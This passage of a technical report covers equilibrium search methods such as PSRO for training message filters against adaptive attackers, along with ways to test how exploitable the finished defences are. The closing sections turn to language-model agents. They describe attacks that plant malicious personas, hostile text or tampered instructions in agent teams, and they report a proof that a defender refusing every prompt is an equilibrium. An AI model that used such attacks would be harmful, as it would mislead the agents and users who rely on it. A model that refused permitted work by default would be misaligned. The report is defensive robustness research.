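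The defender can deploy a different mixture from the one used in training. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two mixtures as separate design choices. For a message filter, the designer could train against a smoothed mixture, which exposes new policies to more opponents, and still deploy the equilibrium of the final table. Smoothing the deployed mixture as well would give some probability to filters that the search found to be weak.

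Many searches also solve the restricted game only approximately. One common solver, multiplicative weights, repeatedly raises the probability of policies that do well against the current opponent and lowers the others. An earlier method resets all the weights to equal whenever a new policy joins, which discards what the solver has learned. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start, calculated from its average payoff against the opponent's past play. For example, if two old filters have weights 2 and 1 and a new one gets weight 3, the defender plays them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, instead of the 1/3 each that a reset would give. In its experiments, giving past play somewhat less weight often worked better. The paper's proof bounds only how much a player could gain by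 switching to policies that the search has already found, so it doesn't cover undiscovered attacks, which are a defender's main worry.

### How many episodes per table entry

Suppose cars collide in 4% of episodes with one filter and 5% with another, and each collision lowers the return by 10 points. The expected returns then differ by 0.1. But the return of a single episode has a standard deviation of about 2, so after 1,000 episodes per filter the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.09. Telling the filters apart reliably takes closer to 10,000 episodes each, which reduces the standard error to about 0.03.

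The errors also tend to make the defender look better than it is, because the solver gives more weight to filters whose returns were overestimated. The designer should re-estimate the final mixture's returns on fresh episodes before trusting the result.

Filling the table can cost more than training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, assume 1,000 episodes per entry and about 10,000 to train one best response. With two players, training takes 20,000 episodes per round, and a table that grows to M policies per player needs (2M − 1) × 1,000 new ones. From the eleventh round on, the table takes more episodes than the training. (A message filter for a hard task may need far more training than this, in which case the table matters less.)

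Their alternative skips the separate simulations and estimates payoffs from the training episodes. The estimates are rough because the new policy was still learning during those episodes, but they are good enough to identify weak policies. The method keeps a fixed number of policies, about 30 in their card games, and discards a weak one whenever it adds a new one. Standard PSRO took 1.8 times as long on two-player Goofspiel and 2.6 times as long on Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker with a six-card deck, and produced policies that were easier to exploit.

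However, keeping a very small collection brings back the problem of alternating training, because the defender can become vulnerable again to an old attack that the search has discarded. The researchers also acknowledge that it is hard to choose the final mixture without an accurate table. A message-filter designer could use their shortcut during the search, then simulate the full table for the remaining policies.

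Training can also use fewer episodes. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, let both players play their current mixtures once and train both best responses on that shared data. The data contain only moves that the players already make, so an attacker could not learn a new kind of lie from them. Their best version therefore mixes in moves from the policy in training with probability δ = 0.5. It came close to standard PSRO on Leduc poker with half the training episodes. They prove that the resulting strategies are within ε + 2Rδ of equilibrium for each player, where R is the range of possible payoffs and ε is the error of the trained responses. This bound guarantees nothing for their best version, because at δ = 0.5 the term 2Rδ equals the whole range R.

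### When to stop

With exact best responses, the designer can stop when the gap B − W is small. Bighashdel and colleagues list a fixed number of rounds or a threshold on the estimated regret as typical stopping rules when the best responses are trained. The search in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses a simpler test. It stops when a new defensive policy improves the value of the restricted game by less than a set threshold.

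Stopping the search when the value changes little between rounds can end it too early. In the scouts game, the value changes by 1.43 between rounds 3 and 4 and by 1 between rounds 4 and 5. With a threshold of 1.5, the search would stop in round 4 with a guarantee of 4, although one more round would raise it to 5. A stricter threshold helps here, but in some games the value does not change at all while both players still have a lot to gain.

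The last round may not have the best defender either, because W can fall when the solver shifts weight towards a newly found attack. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by adjusting the opponent's mixture while the best response trains. In a message game, the defender's mixture would shift between its filters as the new attacker improved, approaching the mixture with the best worst case. If each round is solved exactly, W then cannot fall from one round to the next. A precaution that takes less computation is to estimate W in every round and keep the mixture with the highest estimate.

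### Deploying a mixture

The search returns a list of filters with probabilities. The defender draws one filter according to these probabilities at the start of each episode, keeps the draw secret and uses that filter until the episode ends. Filters with zero probability don't need to be deployed. In the scouts game, the final mixture is a single policy, "ignore both", so the defender uses it in every episode.

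The 3/7 mixture acts on an honest report in some episodes and on a false one in others, and the payoff table describes only this behaviour. Averaging the filters into one is not a substitute, because an agent that gives A's report a weight of 3/7 and B's a weight of 4/7 in every episode always acts partly on a false report, whichever scout the attacker corrupts.

The returns in the table are for filters used throughout an episode, so they don't apply to a defender that redraws its filter during one. Redrawing gives the attacker less time to work out which filter it is facing, but the worst-case return could be higher or lower. A designer who wants to redraw the filter every ten steps can add that policy to the defender's collection and run the search to find its weight.

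A real attacker may work out which defender was drawn from the mixture by watching how the team reacts, so the attackers used in training also need memory and the ability to observe those reactions. Otherwise, the final mixture may look safer than it is.

### When the search reaches an equilibrium, and how long it takes

With exact best responses and finitely many policies, the double oracle algorithm always reaches an equilibrium. Each round before the last adds at least one new policy, so the search must end. When it does, the attacker's best response to the defender's mixture is already in the restricted game. The attacker can't gain by switching to it, because the restricted game is at equilibrium, so W equals the restricted game's value. By the same argument, B equals that value too. The gap is therefore zero, and the defender's mixture guarantees v.

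The theorem gives no useful limit on the number of rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium uses all three moves, so the search has to find them all. The same can happen in games with far more policies.

Zhang and Sandholm prove that the search can take exponentially long even when the equilibrium is very simple. In their bigger-number game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number scores 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one, and the other player loses the same amount. In equilibrium, both players pick n − 1. If the search starts with both players at 0, the best response is 1, because winning by exactly one scores double. The best response to 1 is 2, and so on, so the search climbs one number per round.

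Now suppose the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. With 20 digits, the game has only a few dozen states but more than a million possible numbers. Random starting numbers help only a little, since the search still takes about 350,000 rounds on average. When both players start at 0, the value of the restricted game is 0 in every round, because they always have the same numbers to choose from. A rule that stops the search when this value stops changing would end it almost immediately, while each player could still gain 2 points by choosing the next number.

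Something similar could happen with message filters. Suppose a filter flags any message more than a certain distance from normal. The attacker's best response is a lie just inside the limit, and the next filter lowers the limit slightly, since a much lower one would flag honest messages. The attacker and the filter could keep making small adjustments for many rounds.

Zhang and Sandholm note that, in practice, PSRO searches tend to reach strong play in tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to enumerate. Some of their lower bounds for other kinds of games also assume that the algorithm makes the worst possible choice between equally good options. The bigger-number result doesn't need that assumption, and it applies to games in which players have incomplete information, like the message game. Requiring an exact equilibrium can also make a search look worse than it is. In another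 of their examples, one player has to guess a string of k binary digits that the other has picked. An exact equilibrium uses all 2ᵏ strings, but the search gets within ε of equilibrium in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε.

The guarantee is weaker when best responses are trained instead of computed exactly. Bighashdel and colleagues write that PSRO still converges in finite games, given enough rounds, if training has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. But when training finds no improvement, the designer can't tell whether one exists and has to decide whether to train again. Suppose training in round 3 of the scouts search misses the attack that degrades both reports. Neither player then has a new policy, so the search stops and incorrectly returns a gap of zero and a guarantee of 5.43.

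For this reason, the capture-the-flag study calls its result an "empirical equilibrium". Such a result is also called a "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium", meaning that nobody found a better response with the resources available. How much this should reassure a defender depends on how much effort went into training the attackers.

### Choosing policies for what they add to the collection

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general limit. For any rule that chooses the training mixture using only the payoff table of the restricted game, and for any number of policies N, they can construct a game with N policies per player in which the search either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every policy first. The result applies to equilibrium, equal-weight and smoothed mixtures. The table has no information about policies outside it, so one can always design a game in which the best response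 to the chosen mixture is the least useful addition.

In some of these games, a different rule for choosing opponents would reach an equilibrium within S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of policies the equilibrium uses. The rule requires the payoffs of the full game, so nobody could use it in practice. But it shows that the search is slow in those games because of how opponents are chosen, not because of the game itself.

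Their method, Global PSRO, is meant to obtain some of that missing information. In each round, it forms several mixtures of the existing policies, one by the usual rule and the others at random, and trains a response to each. To save time, a single network learns all the responses, with the mixture as an extra input. To test each candidate response, the method adds it to the collection and trains a strong opponent against the best mixture that the enlarged collection allows. It keeps the candidate for which this opponent wins the least, and also adds that opponent to the collection, since it is a useful policy too.

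Round 2 of the scouts search shows how Global PSRO differs from ordinary PSRO. The defender has only "trust A" and the attacker corrupts A, so ordinary PSRO adds "trust B", which gets 8 against that attack. But the best mixture of "trust A" and "trust B" guarantees only 4, whereas the best mixture of "trust A" and "ignore both" guarantees 5. Global PSRO would therefore add "ignore both" if it were a candidate, but it isn't, because it is not the best response to any mixture of the two attacks found so far. Global PSRO chooses better among the candidate responses, but it still depends on the search for attacks to provide the right ones.

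Zhang's team tested Global PSRO on five card and dice games, giving every method the same total number of simulated steps. On 13-card Goofspiel, the measure of how much an opponent could win fell to 0.046 with Global PSRO, against 0.193 for PSRO with the equilibrium mixture and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. These figures are averages over four runs and use estimated best responses, because exact ones would take too much computation. Choosing among the candidates at random, or training only against the usual mixture, removed much of the advantage. On Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, PSRO with the equilibrium mixture did slightly better than Global PSRO, probably because its restricted game soon covers most of the full game.

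The tests did not include message attacks. Still, the idea suits a defender well, because a new filter would be judged by how much it raises the worst-case return of the whole collection. But judging each candidate requires training an attacker against it, and a weak attacker would make a poor filter look good.

### Detecting false traffic data

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) applies PSRO to a problem similar to message attacks. Navigation apps estimate traffic from users' phones, and people have faked a traffic jam by pulling a cart full of phones slowly down a street. In the simulation, the attacker adds delays to the travel times that the app reports, and drivers choose their routes based partly on these false times. At each step, the defender sees only the reported times for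 that step and a few earlier ones, and decides whether to raise an alarm, which ends the attack if it is correct.

The attacker tries to maximize the total travel time of all vehicles, and the defender tries to minimize it. The researchers did not limit the size of the false delays, because exaggerated delays are more likely to be detected. They also made the cautious assumption that the attacker can see every vehicle's position and destination.

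The defender receives a fixed penalty for each false alarm. The researchers argue that the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum game because this penalty depends only on the defender's strategy. That doesn't seem quite right, since an alarm is false only if no attack is under way, which depends on the attacker. This could matter in practice, because if every attacker in the mixture starts at the first step, a detector can raise the alarm immediately without penalty. The designer can prevent this by including a fixed share of episodes with no attack.

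The search started with one policy for each side, "no attack" and "no defence". In each round, the researchers trained an attacker and then a detector with PPO at standard settings, and solved the restricted game by linear programming. They ran the search on two artificial road networks, with 6 and 20 junctions, and on a 24-junction model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. They report that it converged within a few rounds, but acknowledge that approximate best responses do not guarantee convergence. The work needed one workstation and about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory.

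The equilibrium strategies did better than the strongest alternative on every network:

| Network | Equilibrium attacker vs best other attack | Equilibrium defender vs best other defence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 junctions | 19% more effective | 4% more robust |
| 20 junctions | 11% | 34% |
| Sioux Falls | 22% | 14% |

Each comparison used 64 episodes, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). The amount of harm that remains is less clear. The researchers write that the defender limits the deviation in travel time "by" 35%, 24% and 38% on the three networks, but in their conclusion they write "to" 34%. The first wording suggests that the defender removes about a third of the delay, and the second that about a third remains. Since they compare the result with normal traffic, they may mean that travel times stayed within roughly a third of normal.

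The detector also remained effective against two attacks that were absent from its training. One spread the false delays in proportion to the number of vehicles using each road, and the other added random delays in one part of the network. Neither adapted to the detector, so these tests were easier than the equilibrium search, in which each new attacker trained against the current mixture of detectors.

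## Testing how far the defender is from an equilibrium

An equilibrium search produces an estimate of the defender's worst-case return, but that estimate covers only the attacks the search found. To check the estimate, the designer has to attack the finished defender again.

### Training new attackers against the finished mixture

The test has four steps:

1. Freeze every filter in the mixture, along with its probability. Draw one filter at the start of each episode, as in deployment, and hide the draw from the attacker.
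2. Train several new attackers against this mixture, with different starting points and training settings. Give each of them more training than any attacker received during the search.
3. Play each attacker against the mixture for many episodes and pick the one that leaves the team with the lowest average return.
4. Play that attacker for a fresh batch of episodes and report the new average.

The last step corrects a bias. If the return of one episode has a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.06. If 20 attackers are equally harmful, the lowest of their averages will typically be about 0.12 below their true return by chance.

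The reported number is an upper bound on the true worst-case return W, since a stronger attacker might push the return lower. In the scouts game with three attacks, the 3/7 mixture would score 5.43 if none of the new attackers learned to degrade both reports, although its true worst case is 4. The test can therefore prove that a defender is weak but not that it is strong.

It helps to plot the defender's return against the amount of attacker training. If the return is still falling when training stops, the true worst case is probably lower than the last point on the curve.

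To estimate the equilibrium gap, the designer also needs B, the most that any defender could get against the attacker's final mixture. The designer can estimate B by training new filters against that mixture, but this estimate may be too low. Since the estimate of W may also be too high, the value of the game may not lie between the two estimates.

Two more tests would take little extra work. The first is to train separate attackers against each filter in the mixture and average their returns, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. This estimates what the team would get if the attacker always knew which filter it faced. If attackers trained against the whole mixture do almost as much harm, they have probably learned to recognise the filter during the episode. The second is to measure the team's return without an attack, because a defender trained only against attackers may do worse when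 there is none. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a simulated robot only against an adversary, it forgot how to play against a normal opponent.

### How much a trained attacker can miss

In 2020, Timbers and colleagues proposed learned best responses as a general measure of exploitability. Their attacker combined a neural network with a tree search that had access to the frozen opponent's policy. They first tried it on games small enough for exploitability to be computed exactly. Against a trained player, it found 93% of the exact sum of regrets in Leduc poker and 97% in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. Against a player that moved at random, it found 86% and 94%.

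An attacker that found 86% of the regret in the scouts example would lower the return from 5.43 to 4.2 instead of 4. That error would be tolerable, but results in larger games were less consistent. In a version of no-limit poker with about 44 trillion decision situations, the researchers tested players simple enough for them to calculate exactly how much an attacker could win. The learned attacker found 99% of the available winnings against a random player but only 69% against one that always calls. An older test, built on poker knowledge, found 65% against the random player and 99% against the one that always calls, so neither test was reliable on its own.

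The attacker that Timbers' team trained also failed in a way that could easily be mistaken for evidence of a strong opponent. In chess, it learned to beat a program trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not the same program after 100,000 batches or more. The team suspected that the attacker never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. A message attacker usually gets some feedback, because even a slightly longer delay lowers the return, but the same problem could arise in a task that counts only success or failure.

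In Go, the attacker found an exploit that depended on the scoring rules. It steered games to a final position that the program misjudged and the computer rules scored as a loss for the program. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win. A designer should therefore watch some of a successful attacker's episodes, since the weakness may be in the simulator.

Playing the defender against the attacker mixture from the search is a check that takes less compute, but it can be badly misleading. A player close to equilibrium protects itself and does little to exploit its opponent's mistakes. In Timbers' experiments on Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium player won only 30% of what a best response would have won against a weak opponent.

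More recent work can measure exploitability exactly in fairly large games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) presents fast best-response programs for five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has 6 to 27 million decision situations, and one exact measurement takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. The paper also compares seven learning methods in about 7,000 training runs.

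PSRO was largely uncompetitive with PPO and similar methods trained by self-play and tuned to keep their choices more random than usual. In one game, several PSRO settings found an exact equilibrium with some random seeds and missed it with others. These results are a serious challenge to the approach, since PSRO is much more complicated than self-play. But the experiments used only the original version of PSRO, four of the five games were similar, and every run stopped after 10 million steps, when preliminary tests suggested that all the methods were still improving. For message filters, it is worth also training a simple self-play defender, putting both defenders through the same test, and running the search several times.

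Exact measurement needs a finite game, so it doesn't work directly for messages made of continuous numbers. A designer could build a miniature task with a handful of messages, compute exact best responses there, and check how much of the harm they cause the attacker's learning algorithm also achieves. Rudolph's team warn that small games are an imperfect guide to large ones, because success in a small game depends on getting a few recurring situations exactly right, whereas a large game mostly presents situations the player has never seen.

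*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies for the fighting game Street Fighter by freezing each one and training a PPO opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. PSRO and league training, which both train a population of agents against each other, produced policies that were harder to exploit. But every policy lost more than half its matches to the opponent trained against it, so none of the methods came close to an equilibrium.

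### Why old attackers are a poor test

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, showed how good a defender can look before anyone trains a new attacker against it. They started with a superhuman Go program and an attacker that beat it by setting up a ring-shaped group of the program's stones and capturing it. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program. With a modest amount of look-ahead, the final program usually beat all the earlier attackers.

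A new attacker then won 81% of its games against the final program, although training it took less than 5% as much computation as training the program. The attacker's advantage shrank when the program was allowed to look further ahead. The program came from alternating training, not an equilibrium search, but its training data included games from all the earlier rounds, so forgetting old attacks doesn't fully explain the failure.

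The starting point also mattered. Most attackers started from the finished ring attack and found variations on it. One started from a much earlier copy of that attacker, which had only learned to beat a version of the program that barely looked ahead. It trained against a different defended version of the program, found a new weakness in which the program needlessly gave away two stones, and won 91% of its games. The attacker that won 81% started from the same early copy and still found a ring attack, so starting early can lead to a new kind of attack but doesn't guarantee one.

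In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (September 2026) tested simulated robots against attackers that distort what the robot observes. They trained 2,328 attackers against each defended robot, compared with between 30 and about 200 in earlier work, using three families of methods with many training settings each. The settings that gave the strongest attackers against one defence were mostly different from those that worked best against another. A designer who tunes an attacker on a single filter and reuses the settings on the mixture may therefore overestimate how well the mixture defends.

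The choice of method also mattered. One defended walking robot scored 5,781 without an attack, and 4,701, 3,737 and 1,624 against the strongest attacker from each of the three families. A test with only the first family would have missed most of the drop in score, although the results varied a lot between training runs. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same number of attackers, trains them separately for each defender and reports the lowest return across the three families.

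Choosing the defender with the best average score over attackers can be a mistake. In one of Andam's comparisons, a robot that failed catastrophically against some attackers had a better mean and median than one that never did. The same can happen in the scouts game. With the three attacks weighted equally, always trusting A averages 5.33 and ignoring both scouts averages 5, but their worst cases are 2 and 5. Andam's team recommend using the minimum, or the average over the worst few percent of attackers. The minimum suits an equilibrium defender better, because the average over the worst few percent also depends on how many weak attackers the designer happened to include.

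These tests take a lot of computing. Andam's evaluation of six defences took about 8,300 CPU-hours per task. Trying only a random sample of training settings can reduce the computing time. In one trial, the strongest attack from a sample of 56 settings came close to the strongest from a full search of 432, but was never stronger.

### What a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium is

When neither new attackers nor new filters find an improvement, the result is a *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium*. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) defines this as a pair of mixtures for which neither player finds a better policy when given one chance to search with a fixed amount of computation. The pair is an equilibrium relative to that amount.

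If each player's training always gets within ε of a true best response, a resource-bounded equilibrium is provably also an ε-Nash equilibrium. However, nobody knows ε for a message attacker. Calling a result a resource-bounded equilibrium is therefore informative only if the resources are stated too, for example "20 attackers, three learning methods, 50 million steps each". The claim can also be overturned later, since an attacker with a larger budget may succeed where the tested attackers failed.

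Oliehoek's team studied generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to tell it from real data. They used a version of the double oracle algorithm to build a mixture of networks for each side, then attacked the finished solutions with new networks of different sizes. Even small attackers could exploit an ordinary pair of networks, while larger ones could barely exploit the mixtures. Varying the attacker's size is a useful addition to the test, because a defence that holds only against small attackers has probably not reached an equilibrium.

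### What the evidence for message filters shows

Xue and colleagues compared the mixture from their equilibrium search with a single filter trained in the ordinary way. The table gives the average team return over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Malicious agents | Equilibrium-trained mixture | Single filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, hunting, no penalty | 1 | 41.75 ± 0.00 | 40.74 ± 0.23 |
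| CommNet, hunting, penalty | 1 | 35.38 ± 1.28 | 31.91 ± 0.94 |
| TarMAC, easy traffic | 1 | −4.08 ± 0.04 | −4.24 ± 0.08 |
| TarMAC, hard traffic | 1 | −9.33 ± 0.29 | −9.80 ± 0.08 |
| NDQ, three exploding units | 1 | 12.36 ± 0.26 | 11.32 ± 0.15 |
| NDQ, one spotter and two fighters | 1 | 17.70 ± 0.16 | 16.33 ± 0.54 |
| NDQ, four exploding units | 2 | 15.86 ± 0.08 | 15.50 ± 0.29 |
| NDQ, one spotter and three fighters | 2 | 18.39 ± 0.80 | 17.03 ± 0.53 |
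| CommNet, hunting, no penalty | 2 | 41.64 ± 1.90 | 41.25 ± 1.21 |
| CommNet, hunting, penalty | 2 | 36.83 ± 1.71 | 35.27 ± 0.66 |

With one malicious agent, the mixture did better than the single filter in all six tasks. The differences are clear, since the intervals never overlap, but fairly small, between about 2% and 11% of the single filter's return. The evidence is weaker with two malicious agents. For the spotter and three fighters, the intervals are close but don't overlap, so the gain is probably real. For the four exploding units, the intervals just touch, so the gain of 0.36 is borderline. In the hunting game, they overlap substantially, and the differences could be chance.

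Xue's team do not say which attackers these averages cover. The mixture may have faced the attackers from its own search. In that case, the single filter faced either the same attackers, many of them new to it, or different ones, which would mean the two columns are not directly comparable. The researchers also do not report training a new attacker against the finished mixture, although they did so for the single filter and the filter's return fell. The table therefore shows an improvement but not the mixture's worst-case return.

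The attackers behind these averages may also have been weak. In the hunting game, the first attacker cut the team's return by 40%, to 23 points, which implies that the team earned about 38 before the attack. In the version with a penalty, the 33% drop to 20 implies about 30. Both defended teams in the table earn more than these amounts while under attack, so either the table measures the return differently or the attackers did very little harm.

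The results with two malicious agents point the same way. A second attacker shouldn't help the defending agents, because it could always leave its messages almost unchanged. But the single filter's average return was higher with two malicious agents than with one in all six tasks where Xue et al. tried both. In the hunting game with a penalty, it was 35.27 with two and 31.91 with one, a difference well outside the intervals. (In traffic, the returns rose so much, from −9.80 to −1.00 on the hard map, that the scale must have changed.) The higher returns are possible because the filters for one and two attackers were trained separately, but they suggest that the pairs of attackers did much less damage than they could have.

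The paper lacks a simple experiment, which is to train the same number of new attackers, with the same budget, against the mixture and against the single filter, and compare the lowest returns. If the mixture lost clearly less, that would be good evidence that the equilibrium search protects against adaptive attackers. Xue's networks are small, so a few more training runs should be feasible.

### Finding out what went wrong

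If a new attacker brings the return well below the search's estimate, the designer should first check whether the estimate was wrong. If the old attackers also do more harm on fresh episodes than the payoff table predicts, the table's entries are too noisy. To see how much the noise matters, the designer can resample the recorded episodes, rebuild the table and solve it again several times. If the mixture changes a lot and some of the resulting mixtures do much worse, the designer should run more episodes, starting with the filters and attackers that have the most weight.

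If the table was accurate, the designer adds the new attacker to it and solves it again. Sometimes shifting probability between the existing filters is enough to recover the return. If it isn't, the designer trains a new filter against the enlarged attacker mixture. When a search has run for too few rounds, each new attacker lowers the return and each new filter restores most of it. The remedy is to continue until new attackers make little difference. If the drops don't shrink after many rounds, the search may be converging very slowly, and it may help to choose new filters by what they add to the whole collection, as Zhang and colleagues do.

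If even a filter trained against that one attack can't restore the return, the problem is probably the filter's design. Its network may be too small to represent a good defence, or it may lack the information it needs. Further rounds won't help, and the measured gap can be close to zero because neither player can improve within the limits of its model. The designer can train a larger filter against the same frozen attacker, and then one with memory that compares messages from different agents. If either does clearly better, it should replace the old design in the search.

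Because the simulator records which messages are false, the designer can also test a filter that blanks exactly those messages. If the return is still low, better detection won't solve the problem, and the team itself has to learn to act with fewer messages. A new architecture doesn't always help either. Tseng's team replaced the Go program's network with one of a completely different design, and ring attacks still beat it.

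A weak attacker is harder to spot, because it makes the defender look robust. One sign is that the new attackers do less harm than attackers already in the collection, which a true best response never would. Another is that attackers trained with different random seeds get very different results. In the Go experiments, three of the intermediate programs seemed unusually robust, but the last attacker in the series beat all of them, so the attackers trained against each one had apparently got stuck.

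As a control, the designer can run the same training against a defender with a known weakness, such as the single filter that Xue's team broke. If the attackers don't break it, their failure against the mixture is only weak evidence that the mixture is hard to exploit. Attackers often learn better if they start with an easier opponent. A message attacker could train first against the team without a filter, then against a filter that acts on only some of its flags, and finally against the full defence. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, train a group of candidate best responses together and use the strongest. At first, one candidate sometimes dominated and the others never improved, so they trained every candidate but gave the better ones more training.

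Training within the model cannot reveal attacks outside it. The designer has to loosen the attacker's limits one at a time and repeat the test, for example by training two hacked agents together, letting an attacker delay or replay messages, or allowing larger alterations. If the return falls below the earlier worst case, the designer can add the new attack to the game and continue the search. Sometimes it is easier to change the system to prevent the attack. For instance, a receiver that checks the time and sender of each message can reject replayed ones.

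A changed environment can usually be detected even without an attack, because the team's ordinary return differs from the simulator's or the filter flags more honest messages that no longer resemble its training data. Standen and colleagues caution that their findings on message attacks may not hold with other communication methods, network layouts, delays or noisy channels, and a defence could be just as sensitive to these changes. The designer should update the simulator, re-estimate the payoff table with the existing policies and solve it for new probabilities, which requires no training. The old guarantee no longer applies, so the new mixture has to go through the full test with newly trained attackers. If it does badly, the search has to resume in the updated simulator.

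## Using the approach with language-model agents

The agents in the earlier sections learned to exchange lists of numbers. Many newer agents run on large language models, so they read their tasks and report to each other in plain language. They can also call tools such as a search engine. A hacked agent can still mislead its teammates, and so can a web page with planted instructions.

### What changes when messages are text

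An attacker has an open-ended set of options when agents communicate in text. It can lie, give orders, impersonate someone with authority, or ask for one harmless-looking part of something harmful. Inserting "not" can reverse a message's meaning, so limiting the size of an alteration does little good. Researchers therefore usually let another language model write the attacks.

The attacker model often needs help at the start. *MAGIC* reports that an ordinary model often refused to rewrite harmful requests as attacks, so it was first trained on examples. An attacker can also come to rely on one tactic. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, an attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its prompts. When the defender trained too, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of prompts.

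The payoff is also measured differently. A traffic simulator can count collisions, but no formula determines whether an answer is harmful, so another language model judges it. A judge that is right 99% of the time may still be a poor basis for a guarantee, because the attacker chooses the prompts. If the judge passes a harmful answer to a prompt, its error on that prompt is the full range of the payoff. The attacker also gets no reward for an attack that the judge misses, so the defender isn't trained against it.

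Most researchers train both sides together, each against the other's latest version, instead of keeping a table of policies as PSRO does. This saves a lot of work, since ten rounds of PSRO would need about twenty training runs and evaluations of more than a hundred policy pairs. But neither side then trains against a fixed opponent, and nothing guarantees that training converges.

### Training a whole team

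In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents to resist attacks without a separate filter. They argue that a guard agent adds overhead, and that an attacker who compromises the guard leaves the team defenceless. Each agent has its own model, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The attackers first learned from about 4,000 examples of harmful requests rewritten as attacks. The attackers and defenders then trained together, and the defenders also solved maths problems.

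The stated objective is

max over defenders of [min over attackers of E(sum of defenders' rewards − sum of attackers' rewards)].

This defines a zero-sum game, whatever the individual rewards are, if the attackers try to minimise the whole expression. In training, however, each agent maximises its own reward:

- defender: αs + βt + γf
- attacker: −αs + γf

Here s is +1 for a safe output and −1 for a harmful one, t is +1 for a correct answer to the task and −1 for a wrong one, and f rewards the required format. The attackers' safety term depends on the team's final output, while the defenders' term also depends on their own responses.

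The task term t breaks the zero-sum structure. Suppose a corrupted message makes the team give a wrong but harmless answer to a maths problem. This counts as a success for the attackers under the stated objective, because the defenders' rewards fall, but the attackers gain nothing under the actual rewards. The training therefore gives them no incentive to sabotage the team's work, which is what the message attacks in the earlier sections do. The format term also breaks the zero-sum structure, since both sides can earn it at once.

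Pan and colleagues also reverse the weights halfway through training, from α = 1 and β = 0.5 to α = 0.5 and β = 1. When an episode combines a task with an attack, a harmful response that solves the task initially earns −0.5 before the format term, and a safe response that fails the task earns +0.5. These scores swap after the reversal, so the defenders earn more for a useful harmful response than for a safe useless one. An equilibrium under the later weights therefore need not be safe.

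The advantage formula is also odd because it subtracts the average reward of an agent's group in the same episode. All attackers share the same verdict on the final output, so the reward for that verdict cancels and only differences in format remain. With the formula as written, the attackers could learn nothing about attacking. Their prompts did become more varied during training, so perhaps the code averages over several episodes.

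The tests used teams of three agents in different networks. In a chain, each agent sees only the message from the one before it. In a tree, two agents exchange messages and a third summarises them. In a complete network, every agent reads every other agent's messages. The attacks gave a randomly chosen agent a malicious personality, inserted hostile text into messages between agents, or tampered with the user's instructions.

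The corrupted messages are closest to the message attacks in this report. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the share of episodes that ended in a harmful output was as follows, with each range covering three sets of tasks:

| Network | No defence | Guard agent | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 7.4–21.2% | 0–3.5% | 0–0.6% |
| Tree | 22.9–37.4% | 1.7–4.0% | 0–1.7% |
| Complete | 25.1–33.3% | 4.0–5.6% | 1.1–7.1% |

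The training clearly helped, but a guard agent did nearly as well and sometimes better in the complete network. AdvEvo-MARL kept attack success at or below 17.68% across all three kinds of attack. The abstract gives a maximum of 38.33% for the baselines, but the full results include an undefended team at 42.57%.

The final output also doesn't show all the unsafe behaviour. The researchers measured how many agents behaved unsafely at any point in an episode. With corrupted messages on maths tasks in the complete network, this was 45% for the larger models and 50% for the smaller ones, although the paper's text gives a limit of 35%. Unsafe behaviour that a teammate later corrects may do no damage if the agent only writes text, but it might if the agent can send emails or delete files.

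Pan and colleagues do not report retraining any attacker against the finished defenders. The test attacks came from existing methods and a fixed pool of 300 prompts, so the results give little evidence of how the defenders would perform against an attacker that adapts. Compared with training on a fixed set of attacks, training against adaptive attackers lowered attack success by about 12% when an agent had a malicious personality, but only marginally for corrupted messages and tampered instructions.

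### When refusing everything is an equilibrium

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduces Self-RedTeam, which trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. It proves that an equilibrium defender answers every prompt safely if refusals score zero. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, it would score −1 on that prompt, the lowest possible score. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's score at equilibrium would have to be −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing every prompt, so it would not be playing a best response, which contradicts the equilibrium.

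The proof assumes the defender always answers a given prompt the same way. If the answer is random, *MAGIC*'s objection about average scores applies. For example, suppose the value of the game is 0 and the equilibrium attacker never sends a certain prompt. The defender could answer that prompt harmfully half the time and score +1 the other half. The attacker would gain nothing by sending it, so this is still an equilibrium.

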